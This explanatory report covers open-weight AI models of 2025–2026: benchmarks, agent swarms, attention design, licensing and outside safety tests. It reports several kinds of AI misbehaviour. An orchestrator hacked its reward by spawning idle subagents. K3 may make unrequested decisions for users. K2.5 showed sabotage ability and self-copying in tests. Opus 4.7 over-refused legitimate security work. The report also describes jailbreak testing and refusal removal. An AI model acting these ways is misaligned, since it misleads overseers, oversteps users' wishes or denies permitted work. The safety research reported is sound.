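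Other developers' models also scored lower in CAISI's tests:

| Model | Developer's score | CAISI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% | 56.2% | −15.1 |
| GPT-5 | 74.9% | 63.0% | −11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 66.7% | −5.8 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI's score is for the larger model) | 62.4% | 42.6% | −19.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.2% | 25.4% | −23.8 |

This makes it unlikely that Moonshot simply inflated its result, but how close K2 Thinking looks to closed models still depends on who ran the test. It was 3.6 points behind GPT-5 and 1.2 behind Opus 4 by the developers' figures, but 6.8 and 10.5 points behind, respectively, by CAISI's.

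The harness is the most likely cause of the lower scores. Developers tune their harnesses to their own models, whereas an outside tester usually wants one harness that works for every model. R1 was not trained to make tool calls, so a harness that depends on them would put it at a particular disadvantage. Limits on steps or tokens could also hurt K2 Thinking more than its rivals, because it writes so much. The choice of tasks also affects scores somewhat. OpenAI's 74.9% for GPT-5 covers 477 of the 500 tasks, because the other 23 would not run reliably on OpenAI's system.

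An open-weight model's scores can also vary with the company or machine that runs it. A host may handle tool calls badly, or a harness may fail to send back the earlier reasoning that K2 Thinking is meant to receive. Speed can also affect scores, because a tester who sets a time limit may record a slow run as a failure. Artificial Analysis (2025) measured about 8 tokens a second on Moonshot's standard service and about 50 on its faster, more expensive one. At 8 tokens a second, a step with 24,000 reasoning tokens takes 50 minutes.

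It is unknown which of these factors affected CAISI's result. In its announcement, CAISI refers readers to the earlier DeepSeek evaluation for the method and does not give the host, token limit or number of attempts for K2 Thinking. Moonshot does not give a step limit for its coding tests. Because the weights are public, a third party could settle much of this by running the same copy of the model in both harnesses.

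CAISI also tested hacking, science and mathematics:

| Test | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (capture-the-flag exercises) | 40.0% | 40.0% | 73.5% |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on known software flaws) | 50.5% | 36.7% | 65.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 56.2% | 54.8% | 63.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 83.8% | 79.3% | 86.9% |
| SMT 2025 (contest mathematics) | 93.1% | 86.2% | 91.8% |

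K2 Thinking scored an average of 4.3 points higher than DeepSeek V3.1 across CAISI's eight tests. It made a large gain on CVE-Bench but no gain on Cybench, where the smaller gpt-oss beat both models with 49.5%. The 1.4-point gain on SWE-bench Verified could easily be due to chance. In mathematics, K2 Thinking scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on one contest and 7.6 points lower on another.

None of CAISI's eight tests involved web research, where Moonshot claimed its most striking results, so the evaluation does not contradict the BrowseComp score. But it is evidence that K2 Thinking had not caught up with the best closed models overall, especially in hacking, where GPT-5 led by 33.5 points on Cybench.

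CAISI also tested for political censorship, which none of the four headline benchmarks covers. It asked questions in four languages and counted how often the answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese, similar to R1-0528, and 7% in English. It was minimally censored in Spanish and Arabic. A month after release, K2 Thinking had only 10% as many Hugging Face downloads as R1 had at the same stage, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss. These counts leave out people who used it through a hosting company, as many probably did because the model is 594 gigabytes.

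### METR's time horizon

METR measured K2 Thinking's *50% time horizon* on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and published the result within two weeks of the model's release. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on most of the tasks, then runs the agent six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time.

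For K2 Thinking this was 58 minutes. The figure measures how hard a task the model can handle, not how long the model takes, and agents usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people. It also doesn't directly measure the number of tool calls. The model may make 300 calls on a problem that a person would solve in an hour.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
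|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 15 minutes |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 32 minutes | 4 minutes |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 45 minutes | 7 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 18 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 58 minutes | 12 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 hours 53 minutes | 32 minutes |

The best open-weight result had nearly doubled in six months, but it had only just reached the level of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released more than eight months earlier. OpenAI's best model of November 2025 could handle tasks about three times as long.

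METR's result agrees with CAISI's finding that K2 Thinking trailed the closed models in practical software work. It is also harder to explain by contamination, because METR keeps some of its tasks private and checks runs for signs of cheating. The host may have affected the score, however. METR ran K2 Thinking through the hosting company Novita AI, and says that for open models it has to find a provider that serves them stably and correctly. An undetected fault in the service would make the model look weaker than it is.

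The most recent time horizon for an open-weight model in METR's published log, which runs to May 2026, is K2 Thinking's. METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January with *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), but gave no new figure for K2 Thinking. In May it estimated that the time horizon of Anthropic's closed Claude Mythos Preview was probably at least 16 hours, the most that the larger set can reliably measure. Dividing that figure by K2 Thinking's 58 minutes would give a misleading measure of progress, because the two come from different sets of tasks.

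### The four benchmarks in late 2026

BrowseComp is nearly saturated, meaning the best models score too near the top for it to separate them. Kimi K3 scored 91.2% in 2026, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. A fixed set of questions also gets easier as newer models learn more of the facts behind it. *LiveBrowseComp* avoids this by using recent facts, but its questions will also get easier unless someone keeps replacing them.

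Kimchi lists two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, at just over 80% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026, after it examined 138 tasks that its models often failed and found that more than half had tests that rejected correct fixes. It also found that leading models could reproduce some of the official fixes from memory. At this level, a further gain may mean that a model has learned what the faulty tests require.

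Terminal-Bench 2.0 replaced the original benchmark on 7 November 2025, the day after Moonshot released K2 Thinking. Its 89 tasks are harder and more carefully checked. One of the original tasks, downloading a video from YouTube, had kept breaking as the site changed its defences against automated access. K2 Thinking scored 47.1% on the original version, so that score can't be compared with later models' scores on 2.0.

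Humanity's Last Exam remained in use in 2026, but Moonshot changed which part of the exam it reported. K2.5 can read images, and NVIDIA, which also hosts the model, lists its score on the full exam as 50.2% with tools. The rise from K2 Thinking's 44.9% therefore reflects both a better model and a different set of questions. The answer key also has faults. FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory, estimated in July 2025 that published research contradicts the official answers to 29% of the text questions in chemistry and biology. A model that answered those questions correctly would lose marks. The organisers have since started HLE-Rolling, a version they can keep correcting.

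## Longer runs, parallel agents and larger models, January to July 2026

Kimi K2 Thinking worked through a task one step at a time, so doubling the number of steps roughly doubled the wait. Moonshot AI's next model, Kimi K2.5, could divide a task among many copies of itself working in parallel. Later releases in the first half of 2026 made single runs longer and reduced the resources needed to keep a long record in the context window. By July the largest open-weight model, Kimi K3, had 2.8 trillion parameters and scored close to the best closed models on most agent benchmarks.

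### How Moonshot trained a coordinator

Moonshot released K2.5 in January 2026. It is the same size as K2, and Moonshot trained it on a further 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images. One copy of the model, the *orchestrator*, has the usual tools and can also create subagents and give them tasks. Each subagent runs its own loop of reasoning and tool calls in its own context window and returns only its results. Moonshot calls this an *agent swarm* and released it as a research preview, with up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps.

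Suppose a user wants the founding year, director and visitor numbers of 60 museums. A single agent would look them up one museum at a time, but an orchestrator can give ten museums to each of six subagents and then merge their tables.

Assigning credit is even harder when training a whole swarm at once than in a single chain, because the final answer may be right even though one subagent failed, or wrong even though most did well. Moonshot AI therefore trained only the orchestrator. The subagents ran on a fixed, earlier version of the model, and Moonshot treated their replies like tool results, which the orchestrator reads but is not trained to write. Moonshot started with small models as subagents and later switched to larger ones.

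The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

reward = λ₁ × (subagents created) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the final result)

Without the λ₁ term, the orchestrator tended to settle into doing everything itself, which Moonshot calls *serial collapse*. But because λ₁ rewards creating subagents, the orchestrator can hack the reward by creating dozens of them with nothing useful to do. The λ₂ term counters this by rewarding subtasks that subagents complete. Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so by the end the reward depended only on the result.

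Moonshot also changed how it counted steps. At each stage of a task, it adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest subagent and ignores the rest. It calls the total *critical steps*. In the museum example, suppose the research takes 120 steps, and the orchestrator needs one step to create the subagents and one to write the answer:

| Who does the research | Total steps | Critical steps |
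|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator alone | 121 | 121 |
| Six subagents, one with 70 steps and five with 10 | 122 | 72 |
| Six subagents with 20 steps each | 122 | 22 |
| Twelve subagents with 10 steps each | 122 | 12 |

Because the limit on a run applied to critical steps, the orchestrator did best by shortening the longest branch. Moonshot's training tasks, such as searching many independent sources or reading a large set of documents, were too big for one agent to finish within the limit. The prompts contained no instruction to work in parallel.

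### When parallel work saves time

On WideSearch, which tests how well agents gather many separate facts from the web, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. Its advantage grew as Moonshot raised the target score from 30% to 70%. The single agent's time rose from about 1.8 to more than 7 times a fixed baseline, while the swarm's stayed between 0.6 and 1.6 times that baseline.

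WideSearch suits a swarm because the facts to be found rarely depend on one another. The mathematics problem that K2 Thinking solved in 23 rounds would suit a swarm much less, since what to look up next depended on the last result. If 50 steps of a 100-step task have to happen in order, adding subagents cannot bring the number of critical steps below 50. The critical-steps measure also leaves out the cost of the total work, and every swarm in the museum example does slightly more work than the single agent.

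The swarm's gains in accuracy are smaller than they first appear. K2.5 scored 60.6% on BrowseComp as a single agent and 78.4% as a swarm, which Moonshot presents as a gain of 17.8 points. But a single K2.5 agent scored 74.9%, only 3.5 points below the swarm, when its harness used DeepSeek's method of discarding the tool history whenever the record grew too long. Moonshot reports that the swarm also needed far fewer critical steps. On Moonshot's own swarm benchmark, the score rose from 41.6% to 58.3%, but Moonshot designed those tasks to reward splitting the work.

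Moonshot describes the swarm as a form of context management. A hundred subagents with 256,000-token windows can together hold 25.6 million tokens, while the orchestrator's window stays fairly empty. The drawback is similar to that of hiding old tool results. If a subagent misreads a page, the orchestrator receives the wrong conclusion without the page that would reveal the error.

Moonshot also wanted K2.5 to be less wordy than K2 Thinking. It had found that training with a strict token budget shortens answers but leaves the model unable to make good use of extra tokens. Its solution, Toggle, alternates between iterations with a budget and iterations without one. During the budgeted iterations, a correct answer to a problem the model already solves fairly often earns a reward only if it stays within the budget. When Moonshot tried Toggle on K2 Thinking, output fell by 25% to 30% with almost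 no loss of accuracy. K2.5 still used about 25,000 tokens on an average AIME problem, compared with 15,000 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

### Kimi K2.6 and runs of 4,000 calls

In April 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 and claimed runs of over 4,000 tool calls and 12 hours of continuous work, an average of about one call every 11 seconds. Five months earlier it had claimed 200 to 300 calls for K2 Thinking, less than a tenth as many.

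If a single mistake ruined a run, an agent would need a 99.983% chance of getting each step right to have an even chance of completing 4,000 steps. No model is likely to be that reliable, so such long runs must depend on repairing mistakes. This is possible in some tasks, such as speeding up a program, where an agent can measure every change and discard those that don't help. The thousands of calls in such a run may be thousands of separate trials.

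A record run is also weak evidence of how often the model succeeds. In the DeskCraft tests of desktop work, K2.6 completed no further tasks after step 200. An agent that has not finished that kind of work by then is probably stuck, and a limit of 4,000 steps would not help.

### DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2

Long runs produce long records, which take a lot of memory and computation for a model to process. In a standard *attention* layer, every token in the record has a *key*, which works like a label, and a *value*, which holds its content. When the model writes the next token, the layer forms a *query*, compares it with every earlier key, and mixes the values, giving the most weight to the best matches. The model caches all the keys and values to avoid recomputing them. Both the cache and the number of comparisons grow with the record.

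*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a way to reduce the number of cached entries each new token reads. In some layers, the model compresses the cached keys and values of every m tokens into one entry, and each new token reads only the k entries that seem most relevant. If m were 4 and k were 1,000, a token at the end of a million-token record would read 1,000 of 250,000 compressed entries. These layers also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed to preserve nearby detail, and they alternate with layers that compress the cache much more heavily. DeepSeek credits this combination with making a million-token window practical. An agent could still lose an exact figure from an old tool result if compression did not preserve it or the layer did not select that entry.

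Z.AI released GLM-5.2 in June. *GLM-5*, published in February, describes the training methods for the series. The GLM-5 model also uses DeepSeek's selective attention. Z.AI extended its context from 4,000 to 200,000 tokens in stages, training it mainly on long records of agents at work. Z.AI then used reinforcement learning to train it on reasoning, agent tasks and general use, in that order.

Z.AI's other main change was to make this training *asynchronous*. Moonshot had paused the longest trajectories in K2's training so that they did not hold up the rest. In an asynchronous system, some processors generate trajectories while others update the weights, so training does not have to wait for the slowest trajectory. But a long trajectory may come from an outdated version of the model, so the update has to account for the difference between versions.

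### How Kimi K3 keeps a million tokens affordable

Moonshot put Kimi K3 on its own services on 16 July 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, and published the weights on 27 July. K3's context window of 1,048,576 tokens is four times as long as K2 Thinking's. Only 24 of its 93 layers keep a cache that grows with the context. The other 69 use *Kimi Delta Attention* (KDA), which stores information from earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory.

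The newsletter codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, explains the mechanism from Moonshot's technical report and code. Each KDA layer has 96 parallel units called heads, and the memory of each is a table of 128 by 128 numbers. For every token, a head does four things:

1. It fades the old contents. Each of the 128 rows fades at its own rate, which depends on the current token, so some rows can hold information across a whole document while others lose it within a few tokens.
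2. It looks up what the table currently returns for the new token's key, and removes it.
3. It writes the new value under that key.
4. It reads the table with the token's query.

In symbols, with S for the table after fading, k for the key, v for the value, q for the query and β for a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly to write:

S ← S + β × k(v − kᵀS), and then output = qᵀS

The removal step matters when a stored value changes. Suppose a program sets x to 3 and later to 7. A simpler design that only adds would return 10 for x. KDA reads 3 from the table, adds the difference of 4, and afterwards returns 7 (with β at 1 and no fading). An agent's record contains many such changes because the agent edits files and reruns tests.

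A table of fixed size cannot hold a million tokens exactly, since keys begin to overlap after 128 of them. This is why Moonshot kept standard attention in about every fourth layer. Those 24 layers can still retrieve an exact word from far back, and they use a compressed cache that DeepSeek had developed for an earlier model. codepointer's figures, which assume two bytes per number, give the memory each design would need:

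| Design of the 93 layers | Memory for each token | Memory for a full window |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attention throughout | 4.6 megabytes | 4.8 terabytes |
| DeepSeek's compressed cache throughout | 107 kilobytes | 112 gigabytes |
| Kimi K3's mixture | 28 kilobytes, plus a fixed 232 megabytes | 29 gigabytes |

Most of the saving therefore comes from DeepSeek's compression, and KDA reduces what is left by a factor of almost four. For records shorter than about 2,900 tokens, K3's design takes more memory. KDA also saves computation, because a head does the same amount of work at token one million as at token ten.

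At each step, a coding agent resends the earlier text to the model with a little new text added. In Moonshot's typical example, a request repeats 400,000 tokens from earlier turns and adds 4,000 new ones. If the server has saved the results of processing the earlier text, it only has to process the 4,000. This is harder with KDA because every token overwrites the table, so Moonshot's software saves copies of the tables at intervals and resumes from the latest one that matches the request. Moonshot AI charges $0.30 per million input tokens when it can use a saved copy and $3.00 when it can't. At those prices, the input for a thousand such steps costs $132 with saved copies and $1,212 without them.

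### What a million tokens replaces

In the earlier web search example, each step added 2,500 tokens, which filled K2 Thinking's window after about 102 steps. K3's window would hold 419. A 300-step search would fit without hiding anything, so the agent could recheck any page it had read. A run of 4,000 calls would still need context management or subagents, because it would produce about ten million tokens.

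In Moonshot AI's tests on BrowseComp, K3 scored 91.2% when the harness condensed the record at 300,000 tokens and 90.4% with the full window and no condensing. Discarding old material had raised K2.5's score by 14.3 points. The small gap between K3's scores is good evidence that it can work from a long, cluttered record, but BrowseComp is nearly saturated and leaves little room for any method to show a gain. Condensing did not lower K3's score, and developers may keep doing it because shorter records are cheaper.

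*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that Moonshot has published benchmark scores for K3 but no direct measurements of how its attention behaves. An *attention sink* is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of the attention regardless of its content. In an earlier study, adding a gate to standard attention cut the first token's share from 46.7% to 4.8%, but the study only tested contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. K3's 24 standard attention layers have such a gate. Nobody has published the same measurement for K3 at a million tokens, though outsiders could make it because the weights are public.

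### A larger model and nine teachers

K3 has 2.7 times as many parameters as K2 and uses about three times as many for each token. Moonshot AI argues that open developers had been adding reinforcement learning to base models that stayed near a trillion parameters, and that this would eventually stop producing gains while closed models grew. The company estimates that K3's design, data and training methods together let it match K2's accuracy at predicting text with 40% of the computation.

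The model sends each token to only 16 of its 896 experts. An expert learns only from the tokens it receives, so one that starts slightly ahead receives more and improves further, while others receive none and stop learning. To even out the load, earlier designs raised or lowered each expert's score by a small fixed amount after every step. With nearly 900 experts, these adjustments either overshoot or take too long. Moonshot instead uses each batch to calculate the adjustment that would have given every expert an equal share of the tokens, then applies it to the next batch.

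After pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train nine separate models, one for each combination of three fields (general, agent and coding tasks) and three levels of reasoning effort. For the lower levels, it set a tighter token budget and gave a reward of −1 for exceeding it. It then combined the nine models into one by *distillation*, in which a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher. K3, the student, wrote its own answers, and each token earned a higher reward the more likely the matching teacher was to write it.

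Moonshot trained and tested the agents in more than 51 million simulated computers. Ordinary containers, which share the host machine's operating system, had crashed when agents behaved aggressively, so Moonshot gave each agent a small virtual machine. A machine can spend about 98% of its life waiting for the model to write, so the system pauses it during the wait and resumes it in about 49 milliseconds. Moonshot also varied the harness, using its own Kimi Code and rivals' products such as Claude Code and Codex, which should make K3 less dependent on any one of them. It assumed the model would try to cheat, so it gave no reward for a web development task if the project failed to build or only imitated the requested result.

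Moonshot says K3 designed and checked a small chip in one 48-hour run, though only in simulation. For a report on 42 years of the specialised-chip industry, K3 made more than 2,800 web searches and page fetches and over 1,100 data requests from a command line. As with the K2.6 claim, Moonshot chose these demonstrations and gave no success rates.

Training on long, hard tasks also had a side effect. Moonshot warns that when K3 meets a small obstacle or an unclear request, it may "make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf", and advises users to set explicit limits in the system prompt. That is a more serious fault in an agent that runs for two days than in a chatbot, since nobody may be watching when it happens. (The next section covers what outside testers found about the safety of these models.)

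### Who can run Kimi K3

The download is 1.56 terabytes. The weights need 20 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, whereas gpt-oss-120b fits on one. Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors with fast connections between them, which is sensible for a company serving many customers, though a private user could manage with fewer. The version of the model card on Dell's site lists a Dell server with Nvidia's B300 processors as compatible.

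Software for running and fine-tuning K3 was ready the day its weights were released. LMSYS (2026) reported speeds of about 113 tokens a second for a single user, and about 423 with a small helper model that drafts several tokens ahead for K3 to check. At the higher speed, 24,000 reasoning tokens take less than a minute. LMSYS also fine-tuned K3 with reinforcement learning, raising its AIME 2024 score from 43.3% to 76.7% in 12 hours. The low starting score suggests a restricted setup, so the run is stronger evidence that outsiders can already retrain K3 than that they can improve it. Someone could use the same tools to remove K3's refusals.

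K3's licence requires companies that sell access to models to get Moonshot AI's permission if their revenue exceeds $20 million, which covers most organisations able to run K3 for others. The limit applies to the total revenue of a company and its affiliates, including revenue unrelated to K3, and the rule also covers modified versions of the model. The licence exempts internal use, products that merely contain the model, and services that pass requests on to another host. A separate clause requires products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K3". K2's licence had only a display requirement.

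Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the $20 million threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. The threshold appears to be set low so that it covers these companies. Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot Seeks Revenue Sharing Deals With US Tech Giants* cites a Reuters report that Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3 in early-stage talks.

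The licence does very little for safety, because the only uses it forbids are illegal ones. It mainly affects large hosts, which are also best able to filter and monitor what their customers do.

### Newer benchmarks and the Artificial Analysis index

As SWE-bench Verified filled up, developers turned to harder tests. SWE-bench Pro sets longer repairs, often across several files. K2.5 scored 76.8% on the older test but only 50.7% on the public part of the new one, about five points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Toolathlon gives an agent jobs that involve several applications, such as email, calendars and spreadsheets, and a program checks the outcome. Moonshot's model card for K3 reports a corrected version, Toolathlon-Verified. It also includes SWE-Marathon, a test of long software projects, and CritPt, a set of research-level reasoning problems:

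| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon-Verified | 76.5 | 59.9 | 77.9 | 74.9 |
| SWE-Marathon | 42.0 | 13.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3 | 82.7 | 88.0 | 88.8 |
| CritPt | 23.4 | 20.9 | 28.6 | 32.3 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index 4.1 | 57.1 | 51.1 | 59.9 | 58.9 |

K3 matches the two closed models at tool use but is clearly behind them on research-level reasoning. GLM-5.2 is close to all three on Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks but far behind them on long projects, so a short test would have missed most of the difference. K3 cost $2.03 per BrowseComp question, about half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol.

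Safeguards distort some of these comparisons. On 35% of the SWE-Marathon tasks, Claude Fable 5's safeguards triggered a fallback to another model. Moonshot acknowledges that this may have lowered Fable 5's score, and it could easily account for K3's seven-point lead on that test. Customers who trigger a fallback also get the weaker result, so the score may fairly reflect the product even if it understates what the model can do.

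The Intelligence Index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, combines results from many benchmarks into one number. It is more useful than developers' own tables because one outside firm tests every model. In July 2026, K3 was the highest-ranked open-weight model on version 4.1, placing fourth of 580 models and 2.8 points behind Fable 5. GLM-5.2 was the next open-weight model.

Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. Artificial Analysis replaces benchmarks as they become too easy, so the same model can score lower on a newer version. Z.AI reported a score of 50 for GLM-5 in February, on an earlier version, and GLM-5.2 has 51.1 on version 4.1. The difference of about one point does not measure Z.AI's progress in the four months between them. Measuring that requires running both models on the same version.

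### Did Chinese developers copy closed models?

Moonshot distilled K3 from its own nine models. American companies have accused Chinese developers of distilling other companies' closed models, by sending those models large numbers of questions and training on the answers. This breaks the models' terms of service.

After the release of R1, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied training R1 on reasoning copied from those models, but acknowledged that its web data contained some of their answers. Anthropic made the most detailed accusation in February 2026, alleging that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 3.4 million of those exchanges to Moonshot and said they concentrated on reasoning with tools, coding and computer use.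 Anthropic said it had identified Moonshot partly from request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff.

Anthropic's figures are specific, but outsiders have had to take its attribution largely on trust because it holds the account records, and it competes with the companies it accused. Moonshot's technical report on K2.5, from earlier the same month, attributes the fine-tuning examples to K2, K2 Thinking and "proprietary in-house expert models", with some work by human annotators, and does not list Claude as a source. Both accounts could be true if Moonshot used Claude's answers for something else, such as training those in-house models or judging their work.

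Such copying would yield little data by the standards of pre-training, but a very large set for fine-tuning. At 5,000 tokens each, 3.4 million exchanges would come to 17 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the text and images in K2.5's further pre-training. Moonshot had taught K2 to use tools with only tens of thousands of trajectories. However, a copier gets less from a closed model than Moonshot got from its own teachers, because K3's method needs the teacher's probability for every token, and closed services usually show only the text and hide or summarise the reasoning.

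Imitation alone also doesn't easily explain K3's best results. DeepSeek had objected that imitation limits a student model to the level of its examples, yet K3 scored 91.2% on BrowseComp, above Claude Fable 5's 88.0%. K3's attention design and millions of practice machines did not come from another model's answers. Most plausibly, copied answers, where developers used them, saved time early in fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning and larger base models accounted for most of the remaining improvement. If so, blocking the accounts would slow the Chinese developers somewhat but would not keep open-weight models far behind.

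## Outside safety tests of the new open models, January to July 2026

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 without a safety evaluation, so outside researchers carried one out. *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026) focuses on dangers that open weights are likely to make worse. The researchers tested whether the model would help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, how well it could hack, and whether it showed signs of *misalignment*, meaning aims or behaviour that its developer and users did not intend. They tested it in plain conversation and as an agent with tools, and compared it with closed models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

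On weapons-related subjects, K2.5 was about as capable as those two models but refused far fewer requests. The researchers conclude that it might help malicious people make weapons. Anyone with the weights can train refusals away, so the low refusal rate mainly saves an attacker that step.

K2.5 also did well on cybersecurity tasks, but the researchers did not find that it could discover and exploit software flaws on its own as well as the best closed models can. In tests for misalignment, it showed a worrying ability to sabotage work and a tendency to copy itself, but no sign of lasting malicious goals. The researchers call their work preliminary, and behaviour in a constructed test is weak evidence of what a model will do in ordinary use.

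### What GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked and allowed

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June and published no results for hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, measured all three in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that its copy worked properly, so faulty hosting is unlikely to explain the results.

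| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks on known flaws) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF Archive Diamond (capture-the-flag exercises) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

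GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 12 points on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are public, and by 19 on PortBench, a private software test that CAISI wrote. CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than even the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described its agentic abilities as rivalling those of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

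To compare models across many tests, CAISI uses *item response theory*, a method from school examinations. It gives each model one number for ability and each task one number for difficulty, and assumes that

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI then finds the numbers that best fit all the results and rescales them so that each 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. If a model has a 50% chance at a task, a model 400 points higher has odds of ten to one, or a 91% chance. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months before it, and level in hacking with Opus 4.6, released four months before it. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

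GLM-5.2's safeguards behaved very differently depending on how CAISI worded the request. CAISI wrote 30 questions about hacking, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them. It still refused most of them under the most effective of the 30 publicly known jailbreaks that CAISI tried. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 to write exploits in ten tasks from ExploitBench, without giving a malicious reason. An *exploit* is a program that uses a software flaw to make a system do something its owner does not allow. The model never refused, over as many as 300 turns. Security professionals also build exploits to prove that a flaw is serious, so a request for one does not show whether the person asking is an attacker. Attackers have no reason to state a malicious purpose, so a safeguard that responds mainly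 to a stated one is unlikely to stop them.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI scored whether the model answered and how fully, but did not check whether the answers were correct, so the results show how willing the model was to help but not how useful that help would be.

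SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which draws on a TechCrunch report. SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in ability. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

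This seems to conflict with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious hacking questions. The most likely explanation is that SaferAI's hacking tasks, like those in ExploitBench, included no stated criminal purpose. If so, CAISI's 30 questions make GLM-5.2 look safer than the agent tasks do, and the agent tasks are closer to how a competent attacker would use it. Opus 4.7's refusals would also hinder a company testing its own network.

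Henry Papadatos of SaferAI said that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". A slightly weaker model that helps everyone can be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that refuses. Closed models also have flawed safeguards. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that work on almost any request. Unlike Z.ai, xAI and Google can fix these flaws for every user.

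CAISI did not test a copy of GLM-5.2 with the refusals removed, so it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. However, GLM-5.2 was clearly better than other open-weight models at protecting its own users, as none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it.

### How AISI measures the capability gap

The UK's AI Security Institute estimates how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It runs both on the same hacking tests, finds the closed model with a result comparable to the open model's, and counts the months between their releases. Its July 2026 estimate uses two kinds of test.

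The narrow tasks each examine a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak cryptography. AISI sorts them by the experience a person would normally need:

| Level | Experience | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little security work | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
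| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Each model gets five attempts at every task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI used these 70 tasks from a larger set of 96 so that it could include results from older models. When it ran all 96 with 50 million tokens per task, the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones.

By spring 2026, the token limit no longer reliably kept the best models from solving nearly every task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt. AISI estimates that each would take an expert at least eight hours. When a model solves nearly every task, the test cannot measure how far ahead it is, so an open-weight model could come close to Mythos Preview's score and still be much weaker on harder tasks.

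AISI's other kind of test is the cyber range. It built one called "The Last Ones" because even expert-level exercises test skills in isolation, whereas a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines. The range simulates a company's network, with about 20 machines in four separate sections. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A model usually gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each. AISI records how many steps the model completes, so it gets credit for partial progress.

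### Four to seven months behind

AISI published results for two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro:

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model for comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
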